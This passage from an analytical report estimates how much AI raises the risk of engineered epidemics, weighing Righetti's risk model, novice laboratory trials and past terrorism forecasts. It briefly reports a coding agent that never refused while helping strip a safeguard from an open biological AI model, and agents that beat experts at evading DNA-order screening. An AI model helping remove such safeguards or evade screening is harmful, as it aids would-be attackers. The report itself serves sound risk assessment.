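Adding the three groups gives 0.0087 attacks a year before and 0.069 after. If a fifth of attacks escalate, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. With 26% instead of 33% for O, the results are 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05% and rounds the second to 1.0% in his summary. The abstract on GovAI's website instead gives 0.1% and 0.6%, which match the reviewers' medians.

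PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but they account for about 70% of the attacks before AI crosses the thresholds. Afterwards, STEM graduates account for more than 60%.

The trial would directly measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. That rise alone increases the risk from 0.17% to about 0.6%. Righetti also assumed that AI this good would double the PhDs' success rate and multiply everyone else's by ten, which brings the risk to about 0.8%. The remaining increase, from 0.8% to 1.4%, comes from his assumption that twice as many STEM graduates and other people would try once they believed they could succeed. Nearly half of AI's estimated effect therefore depends on a change in motivation that no laboratory trial would measure.

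By contrast, he kept O the same because he expected two effects to cancel out. AI would help people plan, but the people who got through the laboratory stage would be less exceptional than before.

### Why the report's figures differ from the product

Righetti gives each input a central value and a range. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. His headline results, 0.15% and 1.05%, are the medians of these simulated results. They differ from the products above for two reasons, whose effects partly cancel out.

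Some inputs have central values above the geometric midpoint of their ranges. For example, STEM graduates' laboratory success has a central value of 1%, but the geometric midpoint of its range, 0.1% to 4%, is 0.6%. The simulation therefore tends to draw lower values for these inputs than the table shows. For PhDs, multiplying the rounded inputs gives a 0.6% chance of an attack each year, but the simulated median is 0.35%.

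Adding the groups has the opposite effect. The simulated medians for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three together is 1%. This happens because a high draw in any one group raises the total. Suppose three quantities are each usually 1 but have a one in three chance of being 10. Each has a median of 1, but their total has a median of 12, because at least one of them is 10 about 70% of the time.

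The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to about 13% for the AI scenario. Much of the uncertainty concerns things that are the same in both cases, such as the chance that a known virus could start an epidemic. If Righetti has overestimated that chance tenfold, both risks are ten times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by the same amount. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might have no effect.

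Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI crosses the thresholds (range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 after (1,200 to 305,000). These figures are also medians of the simulated results. If those results are roughly lognormal, a skewed shape that he assumes for many of the inputs, the averages are about four times as high, at roughly 9,000 and nearly 60,000. The averages are higher mostly because a small share of runs combine a high risk with a very large death toll. The average is a better guide than the median to how many deaths to expect, so Righetti's headline increase of 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, is probably too low on his own assumptions.

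In a second scenario, AI also helps people find a virus likely to cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance of escalation from 20% to 30% and the death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly risk rises only a little, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it, and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. They gave a range for each input, saw the estimate the model produced from those ranges, and then made a final estimate that could differ from the model's. After reading a summary of each other's reasons, they could change their answers.

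Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) before AI crosses the thresholds and 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) after. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone estimated that AI would triple the risk, from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas Righetti estimated a sevenfold increase. The experts also expected far fewer people than he did to become capable of making a virus. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and his from 89,000 to 981,000.

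This is useful support for the rough size of the numbers, but it isn't independent. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning, including his estimates, and people who see a number before guessing tend to stay close to it. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

### What drives the result

The table below shows what happens when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same. It uses the rounded inputs, so the starting values are 0.17% and 1.4%.

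| Change | Risk before AI crosses the thresholds | Risk after | AI multiplies the risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8 |
| Ten times as many PhDs would try | 1.3% | 3.5% | 3 |
| A tenth as many PhDs would try | 0.06% | 1.2% | 18 |
| Ten times as many STEM graduates would try | 0.5% | 9% | 17 |
| A release is a tenth as likely to escalate | 0.02% | 0.14% | 8 |

All three changes to intent lie within Righetti's 90% ranges. The estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk therefore depends heavily on how likely PhDs are to attempt an attack today. Giving novices the same ability adds relatively little risk if many PhDs would already try, but accounts for most of the risk after AI crosses the thresholds if hardly any would. His reviewers also disagreed about this. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, for instance because they tend to be better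 off, and two argued the opposite.

Righetti's own tests show that raising both ability and intent increases expected deaths much more than raising either alone. If AI raised STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million STEM graduates tried each year but their ability stayed the same, expected deaths would be below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

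### Objections to the model

Righetti is least certain about intent, and has least hope of improving that estimate. FRI's respondents gave between 1 and 100 attempts per million PhDs a year, which he treated as an upper bound because he thought some of the answers were unreasonably high. The top of that range does look too high, because with about 20,000 PhDs who could carry out an attack, it would mean two attacks a year, which the world would have noticed. But a rate of 1 per million is consistent with history, and using it would raise the estimate of today's risk from 0.17% to about 0.45%.

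His own figure also implies more attempts than the records contain. If STEM graduates who would fail are as willing to try as those who would succeed, a rate of 0.03 per million per year among 20 million people means about 18 serious attempts in thirty years, most of them unsuccessful. Hadshar found about two. Righetti argues that public records miss many cases. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year there intend to use ricin. Intelligence agencies could estimate the number of attempts far better than academics can, because they see plots that never become public.

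The steps also depend on each other. Someone who can make a virus is probably good at other difficult things, and someone who expects to succeed is more likely to try. Righetti adjusts individual inputs to allow for this, but doesn't model the correlation formally, to keep the model simple. One reviewer did not know how to estimate operational success given laboratory success, because "they are too intertwined". Righetti also warned reviewers that people who estimate a long chain of steps tend to make each one too unlikely. Ignoring the dependence between steps or underestimating each step would make the result too low.

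Another part of the calculation probably overstates AI's effect. In the trial that defines the Lab Coach, participants get three months and a financial reward for success. Righetti adds the full ten percentage points from such a trial to STEM graduates' success rate, although he estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in a month would last for three. If people who quit early gain nothing, the increase would be closer to three points, and the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. People who continued past three months might gain more than the trial showed, which would offset some of this reduction.

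The 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic raises a different problem, because whether one could is the same for every attacker. If no known design works, the risk from this kind of attack is close to zero however good AI becomes at teaching laboratory skills, at least until someone discovers a design that does work. If one works, the chance of escalation is 40%, and the risk rises from about 0.35% to 2.8%. The headline figures average these two situations, so they describe neither well. Answers from FRI's respondents also clustered near the two extremes.

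The model excludes states, organised groups, chemical weapons and agents that don't spread between people. Righetti starts with epidemics partly because other biological attacks have killed few people. Attacks with agents such as anthrax, salmonella and ricin killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. For such attacks to cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, terrorists would need to carry out ten annually and kill a hundred people in each.

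Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits terrorism at all. Righetti acknowledges that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions. Two people can use a formula to find where they disagree, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### The case that such weapons suit few aims

People who have worked with pathogens for decades often find the public discussion too alarmed. Olvera draws on interviews with them in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. She writes that only one bioterrorist attack has killed anyone since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The practitioners say this is partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and can't protect their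 own side without a vaccination programme that would give the plan away. For almost any aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

AI doesn't obviously change this comparison. Olvera accepts that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, such as understanding research papers and planning purchases. But AI also helps people who want to use bombs, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so someone choosing between weapons may have no more reason to pick a virus than before.

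The argument is convincing for attackers with a political goal, and the record fits it. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who they are, because that person has no side to protect. Righetti's model is about such people and already assumes that they are extremely rare, at 0.3 per million PhDs a year or fewer, so it partly accounts for the practitioners' point. The conflict is over his assumption that AI would double the number of STEM graduates and others who try. If AI makes every weapon easier to the same extent, there is little reason to expect this increase, and without it the risk in the AI scenario falls from 1.4% to 0.8%.

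The practitioners also disagree among themselves about how many people could make a virus. Two gave Olvera estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000. He started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, then removed those who lacked the right skills or equipment and those who couldn't work out the method by themselves. Including the private sector could multiply his estimate by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, who works at the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but estimated that only one in ten knew how to do a particularly difficult step, one in ten laboratories had suitable equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unobserved for long enough.

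Righetti's estimate of 89,000 capable people is global. He multiplied American numbers by roughly 3.5 to 4 to get global ones, so his model implies about 22,000 to 25,000 in the United States. This is within Sharkey's range once the private sector is included, but several hundred times Montague's figure. If there were only 70 such people in the United States and 250 in the world, all as willing as Righetti's PhDs, today's risk would be about 0.0015% a year, or one in 70,000. However, Montague was counting people with access to an existing laboratory, while Righetti's attackers can buy equipment and set up their own. Sharkey and Montague disagreed mainly about how hard the difficult step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Researchers could investigate both questions more easily than they could investigate intent.

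The model doesn't contradict the claim that laboratory skill is hard to teach. Righetti estimates what the risk would be if a trial showed that AI can teach novices to make a virus. If the practitioners are right that it can't, the trial won't show this and the risk will stay near the baseline.

### Other ways to build an estimate

Righetti names only a few earlier attempts to estimate risk from test results. In one of them, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray and colleagues, 2025), experts turned AI benchmark scores into probabilities. Testers can produce benchmark scores soon after a model appears, while a laboratory trial takes months and may be out of date when it ends. But the experts have to guess how much the AI's answers would help a person. It may work best to combine the two, using benchmarks to decide when a new trial is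 worth running and trials to learn what a given score means in practice.

Both methods need someone to describe the attack beforehand, and the "dark speculation" of Carpenter and colleagues is meant to supply those descriptions. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and decision-makers combine the results before the process repeats. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and wind direction specified.

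The mathematics resembles Righetti's. In the simplest version, the total loss by time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. For a single kind of catastrophe, the average yearly loss is the number expected per year multiplied by the average loss from each. In Righetti's model, A × L × O × R × E gives the yearly number and D gives the loss. Dark speculation would add more kinds of catastrophe, such as attacks by groups or with chemical weapons, and some that nobody has thought of yet.

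Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and they expect the process to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. An underwriter estimating the probability of a detailed story may find that it requires several unlikely things to happen together. But underwriters normally work from claims data, and there are none for an engineered epidemic. To estimate the probability of Righetti's scenario, they would still have to guess how many people want to start such an epidemic.

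## What evidence should change the forecast

There are no engineered epidemics to count, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence such as test scores, trials and failed plots. A result should change a forecast only if it would be more likely at one level of risk than at another. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI helps novices a great deal and a 50% chance that it hardly helps them. A result that is four times as likely if AI helps a great deal should raise the first probability to 80%. Even an impressive result should leave it at 50% if the result is equally likely in both cases.

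The table ranks five kinds of evidence by this standard, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | If the risk is rising | If it is not | How far it should move a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests and computer tasks | Scores rise | Scores rise anyway | Very little, now that models beat experts |
| Attack-planning exercises | Plans made with AI contain fewer fatal mistakes | Plans made with and without AI are about equally good | A little |
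| Work by AI agents and biological AI models | AI does specialists' work, and the results hold up in the laboratory | AI succeeds only close to what biologists already know | Moderately, mainly for attacks by experts |
| Laboratory trials with novices | People with AI succeed far more often | Most people fail with or without AI | A lot, if the trial is large and the models are current |
| Real attempts | More people try, and untrained people get further than before | Attempts stay rare and fail at the same steps | A lot, but the evidence comes late |

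### Written tests and computer tasks

Since o3 outscored most virologists on a virology test in April 2025, forecasters have had reason to expect every leading model to do well on such tests, whether or not it could help someone make a weapon. So a score a few points higher should barely change their estimates.

Tests of what people can do with a model's help are more informative. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the benefit was lost even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

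Tests of AI agents, which use software to carry out multi-step tasks, do not involve novices. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that combines biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading DNA-order screening and automating laboratory work. The screening result deserves more attention than an overall score, because the safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) first survey relied partly on screening. But few experts took the test, so the models' exact rank among them is uncertain.

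### Attack-planning exercises

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and outside specialists, describes the largest planning exercise, which involved 527 non-experts. In the chemical and biological parts, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. One group wrote plans with a pre-release AI model, another used only a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

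The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon retrained that model before releasing it more widely. The chemical results were more worrying than the biological ones. Experts rated the model's instructions as good as a specialist teacher's in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. Even the more sceptical of two expert panels gave the chemical plans made with AI an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties, and the biological plans 2.6%. Most published forecasts are about epidemics, so they would not change if AI turned out to be more useful for chemical attacks.

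To count as material uplift in the study, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised an earlier plan. A model that helped only one of these groups would not meet the test, so a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't mean that the model gave no help.

Earlier exercises with GPT-4 and other 2023 models found no significant effect either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which Reflection, the company behind Beam, compared its model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, as a source of help for novices planning to reconstruct a virus. The difference between the models was not statistically significant. The comparison was useful for deciding whether Beam would add to the danger, but it could not show how much either model helped compared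 with the internet.

Even a large improvement in plans should change a forecast only a little, because nobody tests the plans by carrying them out. Experts have to guess whether a novice could follow the instructions, and this is the point they disagree about most.

### Coding agents and AI-designed viruses

In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend and about $760 using Claude Code to undo part of a safeguard in an open biological AI model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes the experiment. Claude Code never refused a request. A specialist had earlier taken several weeks to do similar work, though without some code that other researchers published later.

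According to the paper, the risk of misuse from this particular model is low because better ones are already public. The experiment is stronger evidence about safeguards than about weapons. Forecasters who assumed that only specialists could modify such models should drop that assumption and expect restrictions on open biological models to fail sooner.

However, the main obstacle to more dangerous models may be data rather than coding. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while its training data took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to collect. If dangerous abilities need new data on that scale, better coding agents will make little difference. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are unsure, and how much it matters probably varies between biological problems.

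In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole viruses that infect bacteria. According to Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time*, the model generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers tested 285 of them, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural virus they resembled. The team had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's specialised training.

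This matters to a forecast because, if no known virus design could start an epidemic, AI might speed up the search for one that could. But the 16 viruses were close relatives of one that scientists have studied for nearly a century, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, cautioned that the method may not work for other families. Success with a much less familiar family of harmless viruses would be better evidence that AI can design viruses beyond what biologists know.

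Experts who contributed to a survey of the field by NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described recent progress in biological AI models as refinement rather than fundamental change. They said this in the spring, before *Science* published the virus study.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

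For eight weeks, participants could spend four hours each weekday in an equipped laboratory. They had safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The LLM group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous biology turned off. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

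Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The table gives the results for each task, taken from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

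| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. LLM users who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had more people complete each step except one.

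After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% chance that LLMs help at all. This analysis uses more of the data than the count of people who finished, but it deserves less trust because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

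The models were weakest at the DNA task. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells or careful handling look like.

Participants also differed widely in skill, which the averages don't show. Between 5% and 7% completed all three core tasks, whereas only about 2% or 3% would have managed both DNA assembly and virus production if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other. A few people were therefore good at all of them. Attackers who persist for months might resemble these few more than the average student.

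In other ways the trial was easier than an attack. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide their work, and the virus they produced is simpler to make than influenza. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and get help from other people, which the trial did not allow.

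### How much the trial rules out

With so few successes, one or two lucky people could have changed the result. If two more people with LLMs had finished, the LLM group would have been ahead, with 7.8%. The trial can still rule out some claims with confidence. If each person with an LLM had a true chance *p* of finishing, the probability of exactly four successes among 77 people is proportional to

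p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³

The table compares several values of *p* with 6.6%, the success rate of the group without LLMs.

| True success rate with LLMs | Chance of exactly 4 successes in 77 | Odds against this rate, compared with 6.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 18% | – |
| 10% | 6% | About 3 to 1 |
| 15% | 0.5% | About 36 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.02% | About 1,000 to 1 |
| 27% | Less than 0.0001% | About 230,000 to 1 |

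The trial is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Someone who previously thought 20% was ten times as likely as 6.6% should now think 6.6% is about a hundred times as likely as 20%. But someone who thought 10% and 6.6% were equally likely should still give 10% about a one in four chance.

The calculation treats 6.6% as the true success rate without AI, but that figure comes from only five successes. If the true rates were 4% without LLMs and 8% with them, the trial's results would be only about 2.6 times less likely than if both rates were 6%. AI could therefore have doubled novices' chances without the trial showing it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and the lower actual rates left the trial with only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

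Righetti's main AI scenario requires AI to raise the success rate by ten percentage points on a harder virus over three months. The same increase in this trial would have meant a success rate of about 17%, and the odds against that are nearly 100 to 1. The mid-2025 models were therefore very unlikely to have reached his threshold, even though they had beaten virologists on written tests.

### How forecasters reacted

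The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results. The median guess was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with median guesses of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

Most of the virologists' error came from misjudging how well beginners would do without AI. They expected LLMs to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected LLMs to double it. The differences between the groups could be partly chance, because there were only 17 virologists.

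Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them, although FRI's summary says that most lowered theirs slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

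If novices fail in a trial, it is reasonable to lower the forecast only slightly. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates account for about 70% of today's attacks, so the estimated risk would fall by less than a third even if no novice could ever make a virus. A surprising success by novices, however, could make the estimate several times higher.

FRI also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk of an outbreak if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of people with LLMs and 5% of people without them completed the core tasks, and to 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The estimated risk rises more slowly than the success rate because an attacker also has to want an epidemic, obtain materials and avoid the police.

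### Why the estimate stayed at 0.3%

The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists, which it did in 2025. Yet the later panel's median before it heard about the trial was still 0.3%. The gap is too large to explain by chance. At least three quarters of the later panel gave 1% or less. If half of all such forecasters believed the risk was 1.5% or more, the probability that at most a quarter of a random 77 would say so is far below one in 10,000.

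The panels may have differed in outlook, which is harder to rule out because nobody asked the first panel the question again. The second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first survey, so this change alone shouldn't have lowered the median much.

A difference in the event can't explain the gap, because the later definition was broader, which should have made the estimate higher.

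Some of the second panel may not have known that AI had passed the virology test, but the panel's median forecasts for the trial implied that LLMs would more than double novices' success. The panel still put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, so its members evidently believed that AI could help people with laboratory work without raising the risk of an epidemic very much.

The most likely explanation is that forecasters aren't committed to their own conditional answers, let alone to another panel's. When a survey asks how a forecast would change if AI passed a test, the question suggests that the test matters. By the time AI passes, forecasters also know how it passed and what else has or hasn't changed, such as whether the models still make basic mistakes.

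The same caution applies to the 0.7% and 1.3% from the later survey. Forecasters who read about a real trial with a 25% success rate would also learn who succeeded and how much help they needed, and might change their forecasts less than they predicted. Comparing each forecaster's conditional forecast with their later estimate would show how much to discount such answers.

### Why trials age, and what the next one could show

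By late November 2026, the Active Site results were 15 months old. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, who helped run the trial, notes that four leading models came out during it. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28. Agents have since become much better at designing DNA fragments, and DNA assembly was the one task on which the LLM group did worse. The trial is still good evidence about the models of 2025, but a forecaster should be much less sure about those of late 2026.

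Even if the models had not improved, people might now use them more effectively, because users learn and other companies build tools that make a model easier to use. Two fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells could have helped a model find the problem. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* predicts that controlled studies of uplift will overestimate performance in some ways and "badly underestimate" it in others.

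Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using written tests to track new models between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The proposal suits closed models, because their owners can tighten safeguards after a bad result. For open-weight models, the trial would have to come before the release.

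He suggests an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. In a trial of the same size, that would mean about 17 successes among the 77 people using LLMs, if the other group stayed near 7%. Seventeen successes would be roughly 7,000 times as likely if the true rate were about 22% than if it were 7%. FRI's forecasters more than doubled their estimate for a slightly larger effect, and in Righetti's model the risk more than triples when the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus rises by ten percentage points. Such a result would therefore justify raising a yearly forecast of 0.2% or 0.3% to between 0.5% and 1%. A bigger revision would need evidence beyond the core tasks, for example that novices could complete a whole project with a harder virus and find the materials themselves.

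Eight successes would be much harder to interpret, because they would favour a true rate of 10% over 7% by less than two to one, which is too little to justify a real change in the forecast. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

After learning that 5% of the LLM group had succeeded in the first study, FRI's panel gave median forecasts of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, so a success rate of 20% that year would show that most of the panel had badly underestimated recent progress. If the rate stayed at 5% with models that score far higher on written tests, forecasters should give those tests even less weight.

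Repeating the same trial would still leave out experts. Righetti wants researchers to start developing trials for expert teams now, because specialists are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Active Site suggests extending its method to people at other skill levels, such as PhD students, and to other practical work, such as chemical synthesis. Without a laboratory trial in chemistry, forecasters of chemical attacks have to rely on planning exercises and real plots.

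### Real attempts

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety tests understate the risk. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb as evidence that motivated people need less hands-on teaching than many experts suppose. It also reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus.

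The Active Site trial supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument. More than half of the people without LLMs learned to grow human cells, although specialists had expected that task to depend heavily on skills that are hard to put into words. But most participants failed at the other two core tasks, even with better models than Brent and McKelvey tested. Accurate instructions were evidently not enough for most beginners to succeed within eight weeks. An attacker who kept trying for a year might do better, but no trial has tested that.

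New plots could change a forecast quickly. Righetti's report found about two STEM graduates in thirty years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. If that rate still held, the chance of two or more such cases in one year would be about 0.2%. If the rate had risen tenfold, the chance would be about 14%, so two or more cases in a year would favour the higher rate by nearly 70 to 1. A year with no cases would favour the old rate by less than two to one.

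In practice, the evidence would be weaker because the old records miss many cases and companies now look for suspicious users. Anthropic's September report described five researchers who had sought help with dangerous work, but nobody knows how many such people turned to colleagues or textbooks before AI companies could watch for them. A rise in reported cases may therefore reflect better detection.

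This problem affects how many plotters the police or AI companies find more than it affects how far those plotters get. The alleged ricin plot in India involved a doctor and a known poison, so it should hardly change an estimate of how much AI helps untrained people. If police found a working virus in the home of someone with no training, along with chat logs in which an AI had solved problem after problem, forecasters should raise their estimates at once, even if nobody had been harmed.

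## How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts made numerical forecasts of chemical and biological terrorism long before chatbots existed, and the deadlines for several have passed. Most of the forecasters worked on security policy, and they expected more attacks than occurred. That is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but a weaker one than it seems, because the fact that an attack didn't happen is weak evidence of how likely it was.

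### Three forecasts with expired deadlines

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on security and weapons of mass destruction. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the answers of the 85 who replied, who included former ministers, generals and weapons inspectors. Lugar asked for the probability of a "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. The average answer was 32.6% and the median 20%. For a chemical attack, the average was 30.5% and the median 15%.

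No biological attack came close to causing "numerous" deaths. Righetti counts nine deaths from such attacks over the half-century to 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. The chemical question is harder to settle because Lugar didn't say how many deaths were "numerous" or whether the chemical itself had to cause them. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up several lorries loaded with chlorine, and the explosions killed far more people than the gas did.

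The best-known forecast came from the WMD Commission, which Congress set up under former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. Its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, called it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and said a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. According to the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, which criticized the commission for never explaining the basis for its prediction, hundreds of news reports led with it. A 2009 public health paper, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, took the threat seriously but also called the prediction "arguably not substantiated".

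Even Henry Sokolski, one of the commission's nine members, objected. He told the Arms Control Association for its article *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Graham had argued the month before that even the anthrax letters, which killed five people, cost billions of dollars. In the five years from the forecast to the end of 2013, no terrorist killed anyone with a biological or nuclear weapon. However, President Obama and a senator were among the targets of letters containing ricin in April 2013. The commission had written only that terrorists would "use" such a weapon, so a generous judge could say the forecast came true.

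The forecast was also conditional, applying "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". If no attack came, the commission could say that the world had acted. It evidently did not think the world had done so by January 2010, when it repeated the forecast and was still calling for an urgent expansion of work on vaccines (WMD Commission, 2010).

In 2015, *Science* published a survey by Boddie and colleagues of 59 people with experience of biological weapons policy, including past and present US officials. Respondents estimated the chance of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years, according to Climateer Investing's *Risk* (2015), a blog post that reproduces an Ars Technica article on the survey. They saw each other's answers and could revise their own, but the final answers still ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. No such attack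 is publicly known to have happened by 2025.

| Forecast | Event | Answer | Deadline | Yearly equivalent at constant risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, biological | Major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 32.6% (average), 20% (median) | 2015 | 3.9%, 2.2% | Did not happen |
| Lugar, chemical | The same, with a chemical weapon | 30.5% (average), 15% (median) | 2015 | 3.6%, 1.6% | Depends on the chlorine bombs |
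| WMD Commission | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | More than 50% | End of 2013 | More than 13% | No deaths; depends on the ricin letters |
| Boddie and colleagues | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people | 57.5% (average) | 2025 | 8.2% | No known attack |

Past attacks gave some reason for a lower answer in 2015. In the previous forty years, only one biological attack by terrorists had clearly affected more than 100 people. MIT Technology Review recounts that the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon in 1984. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. One attack in forty years suggests a chance of about 22% per decade, well under half the experts' average. But "affecting" can be read broadly, and a respondent who counted the thousands of people who took antibiotics after the anthrax letters would have started from a higher rate.

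### Why one quiet decade refutes almost nobody

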